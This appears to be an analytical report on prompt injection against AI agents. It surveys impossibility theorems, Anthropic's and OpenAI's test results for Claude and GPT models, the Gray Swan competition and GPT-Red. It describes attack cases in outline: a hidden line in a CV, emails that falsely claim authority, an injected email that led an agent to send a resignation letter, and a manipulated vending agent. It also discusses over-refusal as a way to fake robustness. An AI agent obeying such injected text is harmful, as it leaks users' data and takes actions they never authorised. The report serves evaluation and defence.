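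The theorem also sets no minimum for how often attacks succeed. An operator can make p zero by having the assistant refuse every request of this kind, and could then truthfully claim that no such attack works. However, the real hiring manager would never get an answer. A developer can therefore truthfully claim robustness even where these pairs exist, but the claim is of little use unless the developer also reports how many legitimate requests the agent refuses.

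How much each error matters depends on numbers that are not in the theorem. If the assistant receives 200 such emails in a year and two are fraudulent, answering them all causes two leaks, while refusing them all turns away 198 honest people. The operator might prefer the two leaks if the information is not very sensitive. But that calculation would soon be wrong if attackers noticed that the assistant always answers and sent more fraudulent emails.

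Asking the recruiter would often be better than either sending or refusing. It takes a few seconds and resolves the ambiguity if the recruiter knows the answer. The argument is therefore much weaker if the agent doesn't have to be fully autonomous. What the agent asks the user to approve also matters. In one example that Dongol analysed, the user approves the next use of the email tool, whatever the message says, so an injected call can use that approval to send private data. If the user approves the exact message instead, the injected call can send only that message.

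### Formal results about models and filters

Several theorems published before the November version sound more sweeping. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models in which training has made a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two distributions of text:

> P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

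P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. Wolf and colleagues assume that α is above zero, that the model's weights are fixed, and that the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two parts differ by more than β per sentence, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Then, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

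> (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Because the formula contains only the logarithm of α, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be between 5 and 20, so this would add less than a sentence and a half. The estimate is approximate because they had to use separately trained models as stand-ins for the two parts.

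The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and a limit on prompt length might block the attack even if some of the behaviour remains. The theorem also fits jailbreaks better than prompt injection, because it assumes the attacker writes the whole prompt, whereas someone attacking through a CV controls only part of it. Another theorem allows for a fixed prompt from the developer, but needs stronger assumptions and a longer attack. Wolf and colleagues also score each sentence by itself. That works for a racist remark, but whether a sentence containing a salary figure is acceptable depends on who receives it.

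Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examined filters that work without access to the model's internals. A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). According to their theorem about input filters, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

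The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and recover a request hidden inside it, while a filter that runs faster than the model cannot detect that the puzzle is there. The theorem does not cover filters with as much computing power as the model.

A second theorem covers filters that check a model's output, including filters that use more computation than the model. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. This result also depends on time-lock puzzles, and neither the model nor the filter has direct access to the measure of harm.

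Both theorems show that some unfilterable model exists, but they don't show that all models are unfilterable. In 2025 Ball and colleagues acknowledged that the model they constructed might behave in a contrived way. In their 2026 version, they argue that an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing models' internals needs one that works for every model, so a single exception rules out such a filter. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on these filters, but a company protecting its own model only needs a filter that works for that model. Ball and colleagues also tried 1,097 known jailbreaks on two existing filters. About 34% got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma, which shows that these two filters are weak but not that better ones are impossible.

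Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, address prompt injection by name. They consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it, and prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

Suppose each prompt has a danger score that varies smoothly, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. If the space of prompts has no gaps, there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to a prompt exactly at the threshold. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so because it is continuous, it must also leave the threshold prompt unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics with the proof checker Lean.

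In its basic form, the theorem guarantees a failure only exactly at the threshold. Under further assumptions about how steeply the danger score rises, a region of prompts stays unsafe. But the theorem does not cover classifiers that reject prompts, checks on outputs, human review, or changes to the model's training or architecture. It therefore does not explain why the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' re-test failed, since they block suspicious text rather than rewrite it.

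### Schneier on the general case

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in July 2026 that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case" but that developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. He was commenting on new test results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. His two claims are compatible because a lower measured rate of successful attacks is not a claim of robustness.

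The first reader to comment disputed that anyone knows the general claim to be true, arguing that the paper Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks and that a different architecture might avoid the confusion caused by putting trusted and untrusted text in a single stream of tokens. The objection about jailbreaks also applies to the papers by Wolf and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues. The objection about architecture is weaker against Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have to decide whether to believe an email about the hiring manager's new address.

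A human assistant would face the same dilemma, having to make the same decision with the same information. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan accept that con artists regularly fool people. They think people still resist manipulation better than current models do, because of instinct, social experience, workplace procedures and a habit of stopping when something seems wrong.

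The essay was also more cautious than Schneier's later post. It called general safeguards impossible "with today's LLMs" and said "we honestly don't know" whether anyone could build a model that handles trusted and untrusted text through the same channel and is immune to prompt injection. The evidence supports the essay's caution, since none of the theorems rules out a general defence.

### Agents with narrow tasks

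Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an agent taking orders at a drive-through restaurant should learn only the language of ordering food and refer everything else to a manager. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem helps explain why narrowing an agent's job could work. A pair of indistinguishable cases matters only if the agent can take the action in question, so an ordering agent that cannot open the cash drawer cannot give away the cash. It might still face such pairs within its job, for example if a customer falsely claims to have paid.

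*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also recommends deliberately limiting what agents can do. It describes general-purpose agents as unlikely to provide reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, and proposes that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

Dongol's guarantee against leaks does not cover agents whose model chooses every tool call. Even for agents with a fixed plan, it permits some disclosures that the user did not authorise. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an attacker uses an injection to get the calendar without asking for one. The assistant is still secure under Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have learned the same information through a genuine request.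 A private password-reset code obtained the same way would count as a leak, since no meeting request would have produced it. To prevent the unauthorised disclosure of her calendar, Alice would need a stricter rule about who may see it, and that rule might turn away people she wants to meet.

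## What zero successes in 129 scenarios shows about Claude Opus 5

The strongest evidence that developers are getting prompt injection under control comes from tests of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and risks, describes a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent in which attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded when auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, was on. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but pointed out that the zero success rate applies only with auto mode on.

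### The July tests

The attacks in the browser test came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model was certain to see the attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and kept them out of training. A program checked whether each attack had worked. The agent ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser.

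Anthropic also tested coding and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical desktop. It attacked both with Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. It had been refined on the coding scenarios against earlier models, and it optimised its computer-use attacks directly on the test cases.

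The table shows results for Opus 5 with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons in writing before it acts. The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes, which make up half of auto mode.

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | none (auto mode) |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios (probes) |
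| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario (probes) |

In coding, Shade broke almost a third of the scenarios, even though its success rate was only 0.56%. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. An operator whose agent does similar work faces a much higher risk than the average rate. The computer-use test also had only 14 scenarios, too few to estimate precisely how common such weak spots are. One broken scenario in 14 is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

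Without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 90% less often against Opus 5 than against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in all three tests. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 31.5% of browser attempts, 7.03% of coding attempts and 7.14% of computer-use attempts. Both models faced the same scenarios, and the differences are too large to be chance. Some of the improvement in coding may have come about because Shade, the attacker, had practised on older models, and its attacks may have suited them better.

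### Auto mode's two layers

The first layer of auto mode is the probes, which check the results of tool calls, such as a web page or a file, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The second layer is a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls the model tries to make. In the recruiter's assistant, a probe might flag the hidden line in a CV. If it missed the line and the assistant tried to email other candidates' details to a stranger, the classifier might block the email.

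Anthropic states that the layers "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. In statistics, independence means an attack that gets past the probes is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. Two layers that each missed 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if they were independent, but 5% if the same attacks fooled both.

To check whether the two layers are independent, a reader would need the attack success rate with only the probes on and with only the classifier on, but for the browser, Anthropic gives the rates with neither layer and with both. The results for other models show that auto mode works well as a whole. About 406 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. For Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model with restricted access, the figures were about 383 and none.

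This is much better evidence for auto mode than the zero for Opus 5, where there were only about 48 successful attacks to stop. But it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. Two independent layers that each missed 5% of attacks would let through one in 400, but so would a single layer that missed 0.25% while the other stopped nothing. In the coding test of Opus 4.8, the probes let through about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If they did equally well in the browser, the classifier must have stopped about 99% of the rest. Even a classifier that good could tend to fail on the same attacks as the probes.

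There is some reason to expect the probes and the classifier to fail on the same attacks. False claims of permission, like those that worked for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker, could get past the probes and also make the resulting action look legitimate to the classifier. The browser results aren't broken down by type of attack, so we can't tell from them whether a single false claim can defeat both layers.

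The results also don't include how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked. A safeguard that blocked every action would also reduce successful attacks to zero, and PIGuard, one of the twelve retested defences, blocked a great deal of harmless text. Auto mode is probably much less disruptive than PIGuard, since Anthropic had made it the default in Claude Code, its coding product, by September 2026. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but users can leave auto mode off. The browser test did not cover probes without auto mode, so neither the 3.70% nor the zero applies to that configuration.

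### What a zero can rule out

Suppose the attackers can break a share p of all scenarios like those in the browser test. The chance that they break none in a random sample of 129 is:

> (1 − p)^129

If the true share of scenarios that can be broken were about 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would have a 5% chance of finding no successes. If the share were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one. Statisticians call 2.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The result is compatible with a true rate of zero and with one broken scenario in 44.

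Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent trials would lower the bound to 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. Without safeguards, the roughly 48 successes all fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded on average. After the first few attempts at a scenario, further ones therefore add little information.

The bound of 2.3% also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic selected the scenarios. The bound applies to other scenarios that Anthropic might select in the same way, with similar attackers and ten attempts each.

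How the attackers prepared matters even more. Anthropic described the July browser test as adaptive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a revised set of 110 browser scenarios. It explains that the attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had studied auto mode and revised an attack to get past it. The zero would then be close to a result on a static benchmark, like PIGuard's zero before the adaptive re-test.

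### The Gray Swan competition and benchmark

Opus 5 also did well on a benchmark from outside Anthropic, which grew out of a public competition on Gray Swan's website. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the competition than CAISI's report. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents in tool use, coding and computer use. Of their roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

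Participants controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. They could see the preceding conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the action from the user in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because people who use agents often read only the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

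The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them. These rates are lower because a successful attempt also had to hide the action. The most resistant models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but Opus 4.5's replies met the other conditions in only about a quarter of those cases. For an operator who cares about the action itself, hidden or not, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the success rate.

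For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat strong models also tended to beat weaker ones. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of those that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones can therefore make it look safer than it is.

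More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

For the benchmark in the July system card, Gray Swan and its partners used 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The partners included the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and AI developers. Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while other developers' models ran as customers receive them, possibly with safeguards. Schneier on Security reproduced these results in July.

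| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not stated | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not stated | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not stated | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated | 43.9% |

One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen on Opus 5. The comparison is fair in that all these models faced the same attacks and Anthropic's had no extra protection. But the benchmark is static, so none of the attacks was adapted to Opus 5 in particular. Anthropic had already stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached nearly perfect scores.

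A good result on one prompt injection test does not guarantee a good result on another. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the browser test without safeguards, however, 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded, and attackers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the benchmark, but only 0.93% of browser attempts on it succeeded. Someone who chose between them for browsing based on the benchmark would have picked the model that was about thirty times easier to attack there. Auto mode reduced the browser rate to zero for both models, so the choice would have mattered much less to customers using it.

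### From one attempt to many

If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be:

> 1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

The measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives 38%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. As in CAISI's earlier test, the attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attacks worked 10% of the time in two scenarios out of a hundred and never in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%, but the rate within fifteen attempts would be only 1.6%.

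The gap is larger in the coding test. At 0.56% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 13. The risk from this attacker is therefore above average for operators inside those 13 scenarios and below average for the rest, and operators don't usually know which group they are in.

A small success rate matters more when an agent reads a great deal. If a company's agents read 10,000 documents from outsiders every day, and one of those documents contains an attack, the company faces 365 attacks a year. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the company should expect 0.73 successful attacks a year. At 3.1%, the rate for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, it should expect about 11. These averages hold whether or not the attacks are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 52% at the 0.2% rate.

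Real attackers often reuse the same text. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.2% success rate, the email would compromise two agents on average, but the actual number is likely to be more extreme. It may compromise hundreds if it works on the model and none if it doesn't. Customers who use the same model therefore share much of their risk.

The 0.2% is only a convenient figure for these calculations. It may be too high for an ordinary product, because the benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models and leaves out the safeguards against injection. It is too low for an attacker who has prepared specifically for Opus 5.

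### How realistic the attackers were

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios as in the test and makes many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and risks detection by trying repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about their competition and regard its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks.

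This is a good argument when the attacker is someone such as a job applicant who sends a single CV, because the rate for one attempt then describes the risk better than the rate for 200. It is weaker when the attacker owns a web page that many agents visit, because each visit is another attempt and the owner can change the page at any time, perhaps after testing the attack on the same product. Repetition leads to detection only if somebody notices the failures, and users who read only the agent's final reply may not.

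In other ways the tests were easier on the model than real use would be. The scenarios were fixed, so an attacker could not abandon a hard one for a different task or tool, whereas a real attacker would look for the easiest option. In the coding tests, Shade had also developed its methods on older models and could not adapt them to Opus 5.

A live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for successful attacks on the new model, avoids some of these limits. Anthropic had reported bounty results for earlier models, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the model came out. The September system card has no bounty results either.

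### The same model in September

Anthropic tested Opus 5 again for the September system card, and most of the model's results were worse. It also reported on Fable 5.1, the generally available version of its most capable model at that time. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken for both models with thinking on. The safeguards are probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

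| Test | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Coding, July's Shade | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

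Gray Swan had trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It broke every coding scenario on Opus 5, even with probes on. The July rate of 0.56% was accurate for the July attacker, but it did not indicate that another attacker would succeed in more than 90% of attempts at the same 40 scenarios.

Anthropic considers the new attacker a useful stress test, well beyond what it expects in the real world, and plans to make it the main coding test. Probes still stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5. The coding tests didn't include auto mode's second layer, so they don't show how many of the remaining attacks it would catch. The published browser tests haven't included an attacker this strong, which makes their zero successes harder to interpret.

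The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% with the original Shade has a different cause, at least in part. Anthropic's products have classifiers that detect requests related to hacking or biology and pass them to an older model. This safeguard made the whole system easier to attack by injection, and Anthropic's September tests were the first to include it. The older model, Opus 4.8, answered 57% of the coding requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in that test came through Opus 4.8.

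With the stronger Shade, too, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is promising, but the hacking classifier had not flagged these requests, and they may have contained milder attacks than the others. In any case, customers get the whole system, including the fallback. Opus 5's results are not promising in the same way, because some of the successful attacks were on Opus 5 itself.

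The only attack that succeeded against auto mode in September also resulted from fallback. It worked in one of 110 browser scenarios on Fable 5, the previous version of Fable, after Opus 4.8 had taken over the session. Anthropic reviewed the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. In a test of 110 scenarios, one success raises the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate from 2.7% to 4.2%.

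Gray Swan also found that in its earlier coding and computer-use tests, runs labelled "without thinking" had mistakenly let the newer Claude models think. In July, Opus 5 appeared to fail in only one computer-use scenario in every configuration, with or without thinking and with or without probes. With thinking properly off, it failed in four of the 14 scenarios without probes and five with them, and the share of successful attacks rose to 3.57% and 3.29% respectively. Users who turn thinking off to save time or money take on a risk that the July figures did not show.

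Gray Swan's benchmark had also grown, to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate for Opus 5 within fifteen attempts was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July, although some of the increase may come from the fallback. Fable 5.1 had the best result, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Nearly all the successful attacks on it were in computer use, where the rate within fifteen attempts was 4.1%. Anthropic kept its lead over other developers on the larger benchmark. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

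### Later models and pasted text

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the improvement has also reached Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick and repetitive work.

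According to the same system card, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the problem as text that staff paste into the chat, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, includes pasted text among the behaviours that need special handling. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a message puts a stranger's words where the user's own words normally go. Anthropic describes the probes as inspecting the results of tool calls, so they might not check the pasted CV.

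Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions of its most capable model in November. Customers who move to Fable 5.2 can't assume that the attack success rates for Fable 5.1 still apply, since Opus 5.5 became more resistant to attacks in web pages but more vulnerable to attacks in pasted text.

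## OpenAI's training against an automated attacker

OpenAI has also made its models much harder to attack by injection, while acknowledging that the problem may never go away. Its December 2025 post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, is about the company's web browser. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types as the user would, so a successful attack could do almost anything the user can do in a browser, from forwarding email to sending money.

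OpenAI said prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of the attack makes it challenging to offer deterministic security guarantees, which would hold every time, whatever the attacker wrote. Its weaker promise was to find attacks before outsiders do and to keep making them more difficult and costly.

The post accompanied an update to Atlas that OpenAI made after discovering a new class of attacks itself. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. Before settling on an attack, this model can try a candidate on a simulated copy of the agent, see how the copy reasons and acts, and revise the text. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker can learn more from each failure than they can. In one demonstration, the attacker planted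 an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that had worked, and used records of them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI said the automated attacker had found strategies that its human testers had missed. But it published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so users could not tell how much safer Atlas had become.

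### Planning for an agent that will sometimes be misled

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) took the comparison with social engineering further. Early injections were often blunt commands. As models learned to ignore these, the most effective attacks came to look like ordinary messages with a false story. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025. It posed as a follow-up to a meeting, claimed that the assistant had authority to handle employee data, and worked 50% of the time in tests that used one particular user request.

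OpenAI thinks filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the context it needs. The company therefore recommends designing systems to limit the harm a misled agent can do.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so ordinary software caps the refunds and flags possible phishing emails. OpenAI suggests asking what controls a person in the agent's job would have and giving the agent the same ones. It also looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. To steal other candidates' details through the recruiter's assistant, an attacker needs both a source, the CV, and a sink, the email tool.

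The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. It may mislead because a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas an attacker can reuse the same text on every copy of a model. Limits on refunds or email therefore matter more for agents than for people. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, although such a model may be impractical or too expensive for some uses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem would still apply to it.

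### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced a much stronger attacker in July. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model built to find attacks on other models. OpenAI uses those attacks to train the models it sells, and keeps GPT‑Red internal so that criminals can't use it.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, training alongside a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward whenever an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. The task requirement matters because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to do nothing. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks to keep earning rewards.

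By the end of this training, the attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped train each production model since GPT-5.3. The method is a form of adversarial training, which had given image classifiers real protection against the type of attack they trained on.

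OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training by recreating the competition environment Dziemian and colleagues studied. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, people broke every scenario and the automated search broke 69%. Automated attackers have clearly improved, but the size of GPT-Red's lead is uncertain because OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts each side made.

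GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The system allowed no price below $0.50, so it already had a limit of the kind OpenAI had recommended in March, but that limit was far too low for expensive goods.

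### The reported failure rates

OpenAI added a set of GPT-Red tests to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 3 August. The tests cover direct and indirect injection. An indirect attack succeeds if it makes an agent do something outside the user's request. The attacker controls only one message in the final attack, and the results are rates per attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The indirect rate, about 75 times as high, is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' documents. TechRepublic points out that neither percentage is the probability of a breach in a real product.

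OpenAI reported that ordinary capabilities had not suffered and that the model did not owe its better results to refusing legitimate requests.

Sol resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's older tests, which used known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. GPT-5.1 had resisted 64.9% of them. On another older test, covering search and calls to other software, Sol failed 9.0% of the time. Surprisingly, these known attacks did better than GPT-Red, a powerful attacker built for the purpose. The scenarios may have been harder, or Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's methods better than other methods.

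In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired both older tests because they were too easy for recent models. Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate of 0.21% was about one eighteenth of Sol's. It also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

The improvement was smaller in a less capable model of the same generation. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which imply a failure rate of 2.87% on indirect attacks. If the tests were the same, that is about 14 times Astra's rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers the next versions of both models, to which the GPT-6 rates do not apply.

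A lower attack success rate also protects users less if their agents read more. At the end of September, OpenAI added a section to the Astra card about dots, always-on agents that run on the model. If an always-on agent encountered 18 times as many attacks as its predecessor, the expected number of successful attacks would stay about the same, even with the drop in success rate from 3.77% to 0.21%.

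### What a developer's own attacker can certify

GPT-Red has advantages that few outsiders can match, including enormous computing power and practice against OpenAI's own models. Each successful attack it finds reveals a weakness that OpenAI can train against. Its failures are also better evidence of robustness than the failures of attacks from an old benchmark. But the figures cover only one attacker sending one message in OpenAI's scenarios, so they fall far short of establishing complete robustness.

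OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the same attacker whose attacks it had used to train the model. OpenAI had held the test scenarios back from training, so the model had not merely memorised them, but it could still have learned patterns specific to GPT-Red. OpenAI used a stricter check for jailbreaks in its Astra tests, where half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. Changing the attacker can make a large difference, as Anthropic found when a stronger version of Shade succeeded in more than 90% of its coding attempts on Opus 5.

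An average success rate can also hide attacks that work much more often. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10%. That is a large improvement, but this class could still succeed far more often than the overall 0.05%.

The table shows results from the Gray Swan benchmark, an external test, beside OpenAI's. The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, and the September figures come from OpenAI, which used a larger set of 1,810 attacks.

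| Model | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, share of attempts | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% (July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% (July), 27.0% (September) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% (September) |

Sol's 3.77% is a rate per attempt, while its 20.0% allows fifteen attempts at each scenario, so the two figures are compatible. For a single attempt on Sol, the July benchmark gave 3.1%, much closer to OpenAI's figure. But even those two rates measure different things. GPT-Red writes new attacks and counts any task outside the user's request as a success, while Gray Swan uses a fixed set of attacks and counts harmful actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. OpenAI's models may also have had extra safeguards in the Gray Swan test.

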